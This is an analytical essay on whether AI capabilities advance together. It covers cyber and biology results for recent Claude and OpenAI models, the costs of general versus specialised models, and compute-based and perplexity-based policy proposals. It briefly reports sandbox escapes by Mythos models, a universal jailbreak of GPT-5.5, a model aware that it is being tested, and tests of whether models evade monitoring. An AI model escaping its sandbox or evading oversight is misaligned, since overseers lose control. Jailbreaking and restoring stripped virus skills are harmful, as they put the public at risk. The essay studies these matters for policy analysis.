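Opus soon caught up with Mythos on cyber tests. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, built complete exploits in 222 of its 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model matches Fable 5.1 in most kinds of work, and its running costs are 40% below those of Opus 5.

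Opus 5.5 could be the strongest case of bundling so far if Anthropic again avoided cyber training. But Anthropic's summary of the model's cyber results, unlike its summary for Opus 5, does not mention training, so the results show only that the lead in exploitation did not last, but not why.

Cyber skill has also reached cheaper models. Sonnet 5 was so much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks that Anthropic gave it lighter safeguards. Sonnet 5.5, released in late September, was the first Sonnet to carry the stronger safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*). It also beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of agentic coding.

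Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one underlying model. The safeguards had become more precise. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its protection as strong as before.

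*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws but less inclined to break out of its test environment. A model can therefore become more skilled while becoming less inclined to misuse that skill. The lower inclination helps against accidents and loss of control, but much less against a person with access to the model who wants to attack someone.

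### Other companies

OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks of Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, it scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. According to monkfrom.earth, AISI regarded such skills as a by-product of better reasoning rather than something developers had trained separately. Deep bundling could explain why the two companies reached nearly the same level, but so could training on similar security tasks, and AISI could not observe the training.

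The two models were probably less equal than they looked. They scored within about a point of each other on CyberGym, but both were close to the highest possible score, which hides differences. Anthropic later dropped CyberGym for this reason. Epoch AI finds that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits on newer and harder tests.

OpenAI also varies access by user, offering GPT-5.5 to the public, a more permissive version to trusted users, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, for security work. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.9% and the ordinary model 81.8%. OpenAI illustrated the difference between the versions with examples of what each one refuses, so the cyber version seems to differ mainly in refusing fewer requests.

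OpenAI's safeguards did not hold up as well as Anthropic's. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

Restricting access cannot keep hazardous skills separate in models that anyone can download. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that one such model, GLM 5.3, could build working exploits for six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Developers had already published fixes for the flaws, but users had not yet received them. Exploiting such flaws is easier than finding new ones, but it still leaves users exposed. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos can delay the spread of such skills only until a freely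 available model catches up.

### Biology

Biology is a weaker test of whether models gain hazardous skills without being trained for them, because Anthropic wants its models to be good at biology. It promoted Opus 5 partly on the model's gains in organic chemistry and in predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Still, the results show how closely useful and hazardous skills improve together.

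Human experts averaged 0.221 on a test of practical virology questions with images. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble. Gene therapies use these shells to deliver DNA, so a better score suggests that a model could help improve treatments. Anthropic also treats the score as an early sign that a model could help design dangerous viruses.

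Despite these scores, Anthropic judged Opus 5 less hazardous in biology than Mythos 5, mainly because of Opus 5's failures in the long protein-design project. This seems reasonable, since making a biological weapon would take months of work rather than a series of short answers. But the assessment depends on a weakness in agency that Anthropic is working to fix for other reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology, and Anthropic released it with the stricter biological safeguards developed for Fable.

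Models have continued to improve at longer scientific work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a trial in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were.

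Redirecting blocked requests to another model also withholds less in biology than in cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began sending Fable 5's blocked biology questions to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did at least as well as Fable 5 on the virology test, so the protection came from Opus 5's safeguards, not from a lack of knowledge.

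## Why companies build general models and what specialised ones cost

Anthropic sells the same model to biologists, programmers and banks, so it has a reason to keep improving every skill these customers pay for. A company that sold only a protein predictor would have no reason to teach it programming. Combining skills in one model is therefore partly a business choice, and how much so depends largely on what it would cost to build them separately.

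### Sharing the cost of a base model

A developer pays for pretraining once and can then sell the result for thousands of uses. Suppose the base model costs *F*, each skill added to it costs *c*, and a specialised model built from scratch costs *s*. One general model with *n* skills is cheaper than *n* specialised models when

*F* + *nc* < *ns*, or *n* > *F* / (*s* − *c*)

In an invented example, a general base model costs $1 billion, each skill added to it costs $10 million, and each specialised model costs $50 million. A company that wants only one skill should build a specialised model, but the general model is cheaper above 25 skills. For 100 skills, it would cost $2 billion, compared with $5 billion for separate models.

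Starting from a general model reduces the training needed to add further skills, partly because reinforcement learning needs some initial successes to build on. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, report that buyers want training tasks the model already solves about 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that can read a spreadsheet and follow instructions will sometimes complete an accounting task it has never practised. A network built from scratch would need other training before it could succeed even occasionally.

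Customers also prefer one system because ordinary jobs mix skills. Updating a sales database and then presenting the figures, for example, requires reading, arithmetic, writing and using several programs. Training tasks increasingly imitate such jobs. Barber and Denain describe coding exercises that now include a project tracker and an editor alongside the code. A model that practises on them improves at several skills at once, even if no single ability underlies them all.

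### Skills that developers buy one at a time

Developers still spend heavily on particular fields. They buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic graders. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in the following year.

Actual spending may have been much lower. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects growth of three to five times into 2026. If Anthropic was spending $50 million, fivefold growth would bring the total to $250 million, only a quarter of the reported sum, though the estimate leaves out other fields and work by Anthropic's own staff.

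Most training tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers also spend about $2,400 per task on computation for training. At these prices, the 1,700 tasks that Mehta, Ritchie and Chen used to improve an agent's coding would cost $340,000 to $3.4 million to buy, plus about $4.1 million in computation.

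These sums are small compared with the cost of general development. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. A billion dollars spent on environments would be about 5% of that. But the $19 billion presumably includes the computation for training models in those environments, so the comparison understates how much developers spend on particular skills.

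Epoch AI considers this spending better evidence for contingent bundling than the pattern in test scores, but points out that developers might buy specialised tasks even if the training carried over widely. A task that improved many skills would be worth more to them. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher wanted tasks that share skills. These interviews suggest that developers buy tasks that transfer when they can, and otherwise buy separate practice for each skill. The sample is small, and many interviewees sell environments.

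Anthropic also funds biology research directly. In the spring of 2026 it formed a research group with its own laboratory and a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Anthropic would have less reason to do this if it expected general progress to supply all the biology it needed.

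### The price of a scientific model

Specialised scientific models use far less computation than leading language models. In a 2026 survey of 1,196 AI models in biology, Epoch AI found that reported training runs ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The largest runs for biology alone were about a hundredth the size of those for leading general models. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs somewhere in the high millions of dollars. At the same price per operation, one training run of AlphaFold 2 would cost less than $100,000.

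The survey included frontier language models and tools for biology research, but computing figures were available for only a small share of the models. Companies may have larger models they have not described publicly. Still, money for computation does not seem to be the main obstacle to progress in biology, which Epoch AI thinks is limited more by the quantity and quality of data.

Developers can also share the cost of a base model that is more specialised than a chatbot. About one in five of the surveyed models were built on an existing model, including 58 built on ESM-2, a protein language model. A base model trained only on protein data can therefore support dozens of uses. Its capabilities are still bundled together, including any hazardous ones that depend on proteins, but they do not include programming or office work.

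### General and specialised models compared

General models have improved quickly at protein and chemistry tasks. Anthropic published these scores with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, in per cent:

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations affect proteins (ProteinGym Hard) | 36.6 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| Designing proteins to a description, without tools | 21.2 | 32.0 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
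| Organic chemistry | 40.6 | 50.4 | 58.9 | 61.6 |

The ProteinGym figure of 47.7% is a rank correlation of 0.477 with laboratory measurements, which is useful but far from exact. Anthropic gives no scores for specialised models on these three tests, so the results show progress but not whether Anthropic's models outperform specialised ones.

The viral-shell test includes a specialised model, ESM-2, which Claude models beat by reasoning alone. But Anthropic calls its use of ESM-2 "naive", and ESM-2 is a broad protein model that nobody had adapted to this virus. The result shows that a general model can beat an unadapted specialised one, but not whether it would beat one that experts had tuned for the task.

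General models have also overtaken some older tools for labelling cell types, which biologists identify by which genes are active. In *CellTypeAI*, the open model Qwen3 labelled 94.4% of cell types correctly in a well-known set of blood cells, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 86.6%. The specialised programs CellTypist and ScType scored 70.8% and 54.2%. The language models' figures are their best averages across several prompt settings, so the comparison favours them, and their training data may have included text about this dataset. Phi4, a small general model, only matched CellTypist.

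In chemistry, Opus 5 matched a contract laboratory's analysis of one compound using only the raw instrument files and a short request. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the model measured the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%, in 19 minutes. Chemists normally do this work by hand with specialist software. One routine sample is weak evidence of how often the model would make mistakes.

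Specialised models are still clearly better than general ones at large numerical predictions that must be repeated many times. Weather services, for example, have not replaced models like GraphCast with chatbots. When Anthropic published pictures of proteins that Claude had designed, it used the specialised model ESMFold2 to predict their shapes.

### Agents that run specialised models

A general model does not have to outperform a specialised model that it can use as a tool. Anthropic tested this with protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran publicly available design and structure-prediction models, and ranked the results. Two outside laboratories then made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

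When Claude Mythos Preview worked on all its targets at once, 26.7% of its designs bound successfully, compared with 22.6% for Opus 4.8. When Mythos Preview had a separate session for each target, the rate rose to 35.1%. But each separate session could use up to 2,500 hours on an advanced chip, compared with about 900 hours per target in the joint sessions, so the improvement may come partly from running the specialised models for longer. Later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a rate of nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 across 12 targets.

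Anthropic compares these rates with the 10–15% typical in the field. That figure comes from a public database of many people's designs, so it does not show how experts would have done with the same tools, targets and computing budget. Anthropic also gave Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to design proteins. Even with the tools, none of the 90 designs for one smooth bacterial protein clearly bound to it.

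Even so, Claude did the planning and correction that people have to do when they use a structure predictor. Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing laboratories, argues that this kind of research needs general models to plan, specialised models to predict and design, and automated laboratories to measure. If that is right, the two kinds of model complement each other, and better specialised models make general agents more capable.

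Companies now sell general agents combined with specialised models. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app in which a general agent can call Evo 2 and the structure predictors Boltz-2 and OpenFold3. NVIDIA supplies the software that packages such models for agents. Basecamp Research (2026) has made its models for designing antibiotics and choosing vaccine targets available in the same way. The developers kept these specialised models narrow, but customers can use them together with Claude's knowledge and ability to carry out tasks.

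### Agents that build specialised models

General agents have also begun to make narrow models. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had worked on a genomics project for over a week with only high-level human input. Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to recognise cells that play the same role in distantly related animals. Anthropic says the resulting model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger.

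Anthropic promised to publish the results within months, but no paper seems to have appeared by early December. A demonstration in Anthropic's *Claude Science* shows an unfinished manuscript about Samosa, a 138-species project that is probably the same work. Until the paper appears, outsiders can't check which tests Anthropic used or how much its scientists contributed.

Anthropic did not name the *Science* model either. The most likely candidate is TranscriptFormer, which was trained on cells from 12 species, according to Biohub's *TranscriptFormer*. If so, it may not have been hard to beat. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) compared TranscriptFormer with a simple method that ranks the genes in each cell by activity and matches the pattern to averages for known cell types. This method has no adjustable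 parameters, yet it was better at transferring cell labels across eight mammal species. On human cell types, a somewhat more elaborate version scored 0.899, just below TranscriptFormer's 0.910.

Being 100 times smaller is therefore less impressive than it sounds. But the simple method compares only genes that the species share, which is harder to do across 138 species, so Mythos 5's model could still be an advance. The report is stronger evidence that an agent can build a specialised model from start to finish than that this model is important.

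Other examples support the claim that general models can build specialised ones. In a test with unpublished RNA data, Opus 5 had two hours to analyse measurements, build a predictor and design new sequences. On average, it did better than three quarters of 57 human specialists. Fable 5.1 trained a neural network on old radar images to map a third of Venus at a resolution of two to three kilometres instead of 10 to 20. Anthropic released the map, so planetary scientists can examine it.

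Agents can make existing specialised models cheaper too. Mythos 5.1 rewrote parts of seven open biology models so that they ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast with identical outputs. The saving in chip time is

1 − 1 / speed-up

which gives 29% for the smallest gain and 60% for the largest. Anthropic says such work would normally take a team of engineers weeks, which many academic laboratories cannot afford.

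Narrow systems are therefore likely to become cheaper wherever skilled labour is the main cost. An agent helps less where data is the obstacle, because it can clean and combine measurements but someone still has to make them.

A finished genomics or mapping model can run without the general-purpose agent that built it, but a laboratory that relies on an agent to plan its work and run its tools needs the general model every day. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which would have stopped any laboratory work that relied on them.

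In both cases, as with a distilled prover, developers have to build the general model first. Agents that build models could also partly undo developers' separation of capabilities. Researchers recovered part of the skill with viruses that Evo 2 lacked by training it further, and an agent could do similar work for someone who lacked the expertise, unless its safeguards prevented it.

### What public money could change

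Public funding could have a large effect on specialised models because they are cheap compared with other AI. A government could pay for about a hundred training runs the size of the largest in biology with the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments. It would probably do better to spend much of that money on measurements. Universities already produce most of the published biology models, and 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey share their training data, so one new dataset can help many groups.

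Without such funding, scientists have good reasons to choose general models. Anthropic offered up to $30,000 in credits to each of as many as 50 projects using Claude Science, or at most $1.5 million in total. That is a small cost for a company that hopes to make its agent the normal way to do research.

Purchase commitments would address a different problem, the small market for a model with one use. A government promises in advance to buy a system that meets a stated standard. If a model would cost $20 million to build and its developer expects only $12 million in sales, a $10 million commitment makes it worth building. This should work best for tasks like forecasting or structure prediction, where the buyer can test the product on new cases. It would work poorly for open-ended research, because nobody can write down the standard.

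Neither measure would reduce demand for general models, and both could increase it if developers used general agents to build what the government had agreed to buy. A funder could require that the finished system run without a general model. It could also pay for shared base models trained on data from only one field, such as ESM-2, so that developers of narrow models could start from something other than a chatbot.

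## Policy proposals that assume capabilities can be separated

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes public funding for helpful AI and a ban on the most dangerous kinds. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies Bostrom's idea about the order in which technologies are developed to AI capabilities. Earlier proposals for an international AI project usually gave the project control of all the largest training runs. Forethought objects that this would stop the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones.

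### Banning some capabilities and paying for others

Under Forethought's plan, only the international project could carry out training runs that exceed a computing threshold and are meant to produce dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities are automating AI research or chip design, and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Forethought worries most about automating AI research, because it expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that research.

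Companies could still train other large models. In the stricter version of the plan, they would need permission and have to accept oversight. In the looser version, they would break the law only if their model meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Governments would use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and teaching.

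Some proposals assume that developers can build an excellent forecaster or policy adviser without also building an excellent AI researcher. Forethought hopes for narrow systems that are superhuman in these fields, like the systems that play chess and Go. But AlphaGo could practise without limit because every game of Go has a winner. Developers can score forecasts of past events, but they have no automatic way to score policy advice. Both tasks also require broad knowledge of people, economics and law, which models now acquire through general pretraining.

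A ban on AI systems that can do AI research would tend to become a ban on good coding agents, because AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments. Claude Opus 5 became much better at hacking although Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks, and AI research is probably even closer to ordinary software work than hacking is. Knowledge of pathogens is a more promising target, since filtering training data has removed specialised biological knowledge with little damage to other abilities, at least in small models.

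Forethought acknowledges that outsiders could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. This could be cheap, since the agentic training that Mehta, Ritchie and Chen carried out would cost at most about $7.5 million. The plan oversees a handful of companies with very expensive training runs, so outsiders could do work on that scale undetected unless those companies also kept their models' weights secure.

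To enforce the ban, Forethought suggests regular capability audits during training, supervisors inside the companies and penalties as severe as prison. It compares the ban to laws against fraud, which work even though they can't list every form of it. That is a good answer to the complaint that the ban's boundary is vague, because a company facing prison sentences will stay well away from the boundary. But auditors still have to measure the forbidden skill, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

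Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate companies' activities instead of AI skills. They want to limit the computation that companies use to improve AI, but exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development. They think a perfect boundary is impossible and would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions.

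The best argument for Forethought's plan is political. Companies could keep selling most of what they sell, and countries outside the project would get useful AI and have less reason to race. Forethought thinks those benefits could be worth slightly more danger. But if coding skill and AI research skill can't be separated, governments would have to either ban a major product or permit the capability they most wanted to stop.

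### Permitting tools and narrow systems

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed barring people from building systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, while permitting powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. For example, AlphaFold has only intelligence, in a narrow sense, and a self-driving car is autonomous and skilled at one job. Developers of systems with all three would be liable for harm even if they had not been negligent. Aguirre also proposed capping any training run at 10²⁷ operations and limiting how fast a system may run.

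Narrow agents and narrow predictors clearly exist, but it is doubtful whether a system can be general and highly intelligent without being autonomous. Bengio's Scientist AI is a design for such a system, and a base model that has only been pretrained is a weak example. But customers could run either in a loop that acts as an agent, so Aguirre's rule would have to cover what customers build around a model as well as the model itself. Developers would also have to give up any skill that models gain from being trained as agents.

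Aguirre's approach has two advantages. Regulators wouldn't need a list of hazardous skills, and developers could choose which of the three properties to leave out. If AI systems turn out to have agency mostly because customers pay for it, liability could change what companies build.

Aguirre's computing cap would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In December of that year, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that these models had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a tenth of the cap, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

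Some treaty drafts set much lower caps but exempt narrow systems. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³, with possible exceptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

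Protein models would hardly need an exception, since even the largest biology runs in Epoch AI's survey were around 10²⁴ operations. AlphaProof would need one. NanoProof used about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations and AlphaProof over 60,000 times as many, which comes to more than

60,000 × 3.8 × 10²⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations

AlphaProof was more than twenty times over the proposed limit, although it could only prove theorems. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computation to make a system very good at one thing.

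A low cap is useful because inspectors can count chips instead of judging what models can do. Exemptions would reduce this advantage. A company might call its product medical technology when it is a general model with further training in medicine, and officials would have to find out what else it could do. The cap would also stop useful general models, while permitting small biological models that an expert could misuse.

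### How the law defines generality

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already separates general from narrow models. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative, so a large model that can only transcribe speech, for example, does not count as general-purpose.

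Developers of general-purpose models have duties such as providing technical documentation. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can impose these extra duties on general-purpose models below that threshold. The factors it may consider include the model's types of input and output, such as biological sequences, which the Act gives as an example. This factor applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, so it does not create a separate regime for biological models like the one in the revoked US order.

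California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, as 机器之心 also reports. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that regulation would become more diffuse and complex once progress no longer came from scaling up pretraining alone.

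These laws use generality and computation as proxies for hazard. This is reasonable for language models, whose scores on cybersecurity tests tend to rise with their scores on other tests, but it works less well for models that are neither clearly general nor clearly narrow.

### A protein model and a theorem prover

AlphaFold 2 falls outside the European definition because its training used less than a tenth of the 10²³-operation threshold and it doesn't generate language. The protein language model xTrimoPGLM-100B is harder to classify because it used about 6 × 10²³ operations, well above the threshold, but generates amino acid sequences rather than language. Researchers can adapt such models to predict structures, rank mutations or design new proteins. Whether those are "distinct tasks" or variations on one is a matter of judgement, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies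 the comparable AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose.

That judgement affects whether the developer has to assess hazards in biology. It has little to do with whether the model would also gain programming skill or agency, because protein data provide neither. Many protein models may not need the judgement, since the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

The theorem prover BFS-Prover was built on a Qwen model that took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations to train and writes ordinary text, so the base model meets the rough test for a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, which here would be about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Further training for a single skill usually takes far less, so the prover's developer would take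 on no new duties as a model provider.

This rule is sensible for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't establish whether the prover is narrow. An inspector could find out by briefly retraining the prover on other tasks and seeing how quickly its general abilities return. Eureka doesn't need this test because it runs an unchanged DeepSeek model that can still do everything else. By contrast, AlphaProof's total computation is above the threshold for systemic risk, but its network can only write proofs. An exemption for narrow systems should therefore depend on the abilities of the underlying model, not on what the product is for or how much computation went into it.

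### Perplexity as a limit on everything at once

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting overall capability, which avoids having to separate capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They backed perplexity as a shared measure, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

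Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two and 1/8 costs three, so the total is eight bits, or two per token. The perplexity is

2^(average bits per token) = 2² = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the average before it becomes an exponent, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms.

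According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and the models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If these losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 at a loss of 0.76, so a limit on perplexity would have to be precise.

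Pachocki's argument depends on capabilities being deeply bundled. In his account, developers' various methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. If so, developers can use loss as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. They can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks.

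Companies would first have to agree on a unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a company split the sentence above into eight tokens instead of four, the same eight bits would average one per token, and perplexity would drop from 4 to 2 even though the model predicted the text no better. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

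### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

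| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was more capable. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, so by that rule 22 points would mean tasks about twenty times as long. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

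Kaplan's second objection is that developers can make loss look worse with little downside. They might change how they end pretraining, or train on something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't notice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

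The third objection is that a cap would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic put four models through similar post-training and audited them for misaligned behaviour. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test. Stronger base models are also harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

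Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, though they think other ways of slowing AI would be better. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up rapidly if the limit were relaxed. They also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But they argue that some delay is better than none, and that companies could extend the standard once they had one.

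### One measure for many capabilities

A single limit on AI capabilities makes most sense if they are deeply bundled. If one underlying ability governs programming, virology and hacking, limiting that ability limits all three. This would also delay progress in medicine and science, but if capabilities are deeply bundled, nobody could have made that progress separately.

If capabilities need not advance together, a limit on their total still allows any one of them to grow. Suppose a rule caps the average score on five tests at 60. A model that scores 50 on four of them and 100 on hacking complies, and so does one that scores 60 on everything. The same rule would block a harmless model whose excellence at medicine raised its average to 65. Regulators would do better to test for particular hazards and leave other capabilities unrestricted.

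OpenAI's figures count against the idea that pretraining loss captures whatever different skills share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training. The figures don't prove the broader claim of a contingent world, because reinforcement learning raised o3's score on an index that combines many tests, so it seems to have improved many skills at once. The filtering experiments are better evidence of separation, because they imply that two models with nearly equal overall loss could differ greatly in what they know about viruses.

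Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. In a contingent world, the index has the same weakness as loss because it also reduces many skills to one number, but the evasion tests measure a particular danger directly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants monitoring and AI's share of development work to get as much attention as the usual performance measures.

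Kaplan's list is harder to turn into a rule than a single threshold because companies would have to agree on several limits and decide what to do when a model exceeded some but not others. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a restriction on use that doesn't require measuring capabilities. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait delays this use whether or not the model could have been built without the ability to improve other models.
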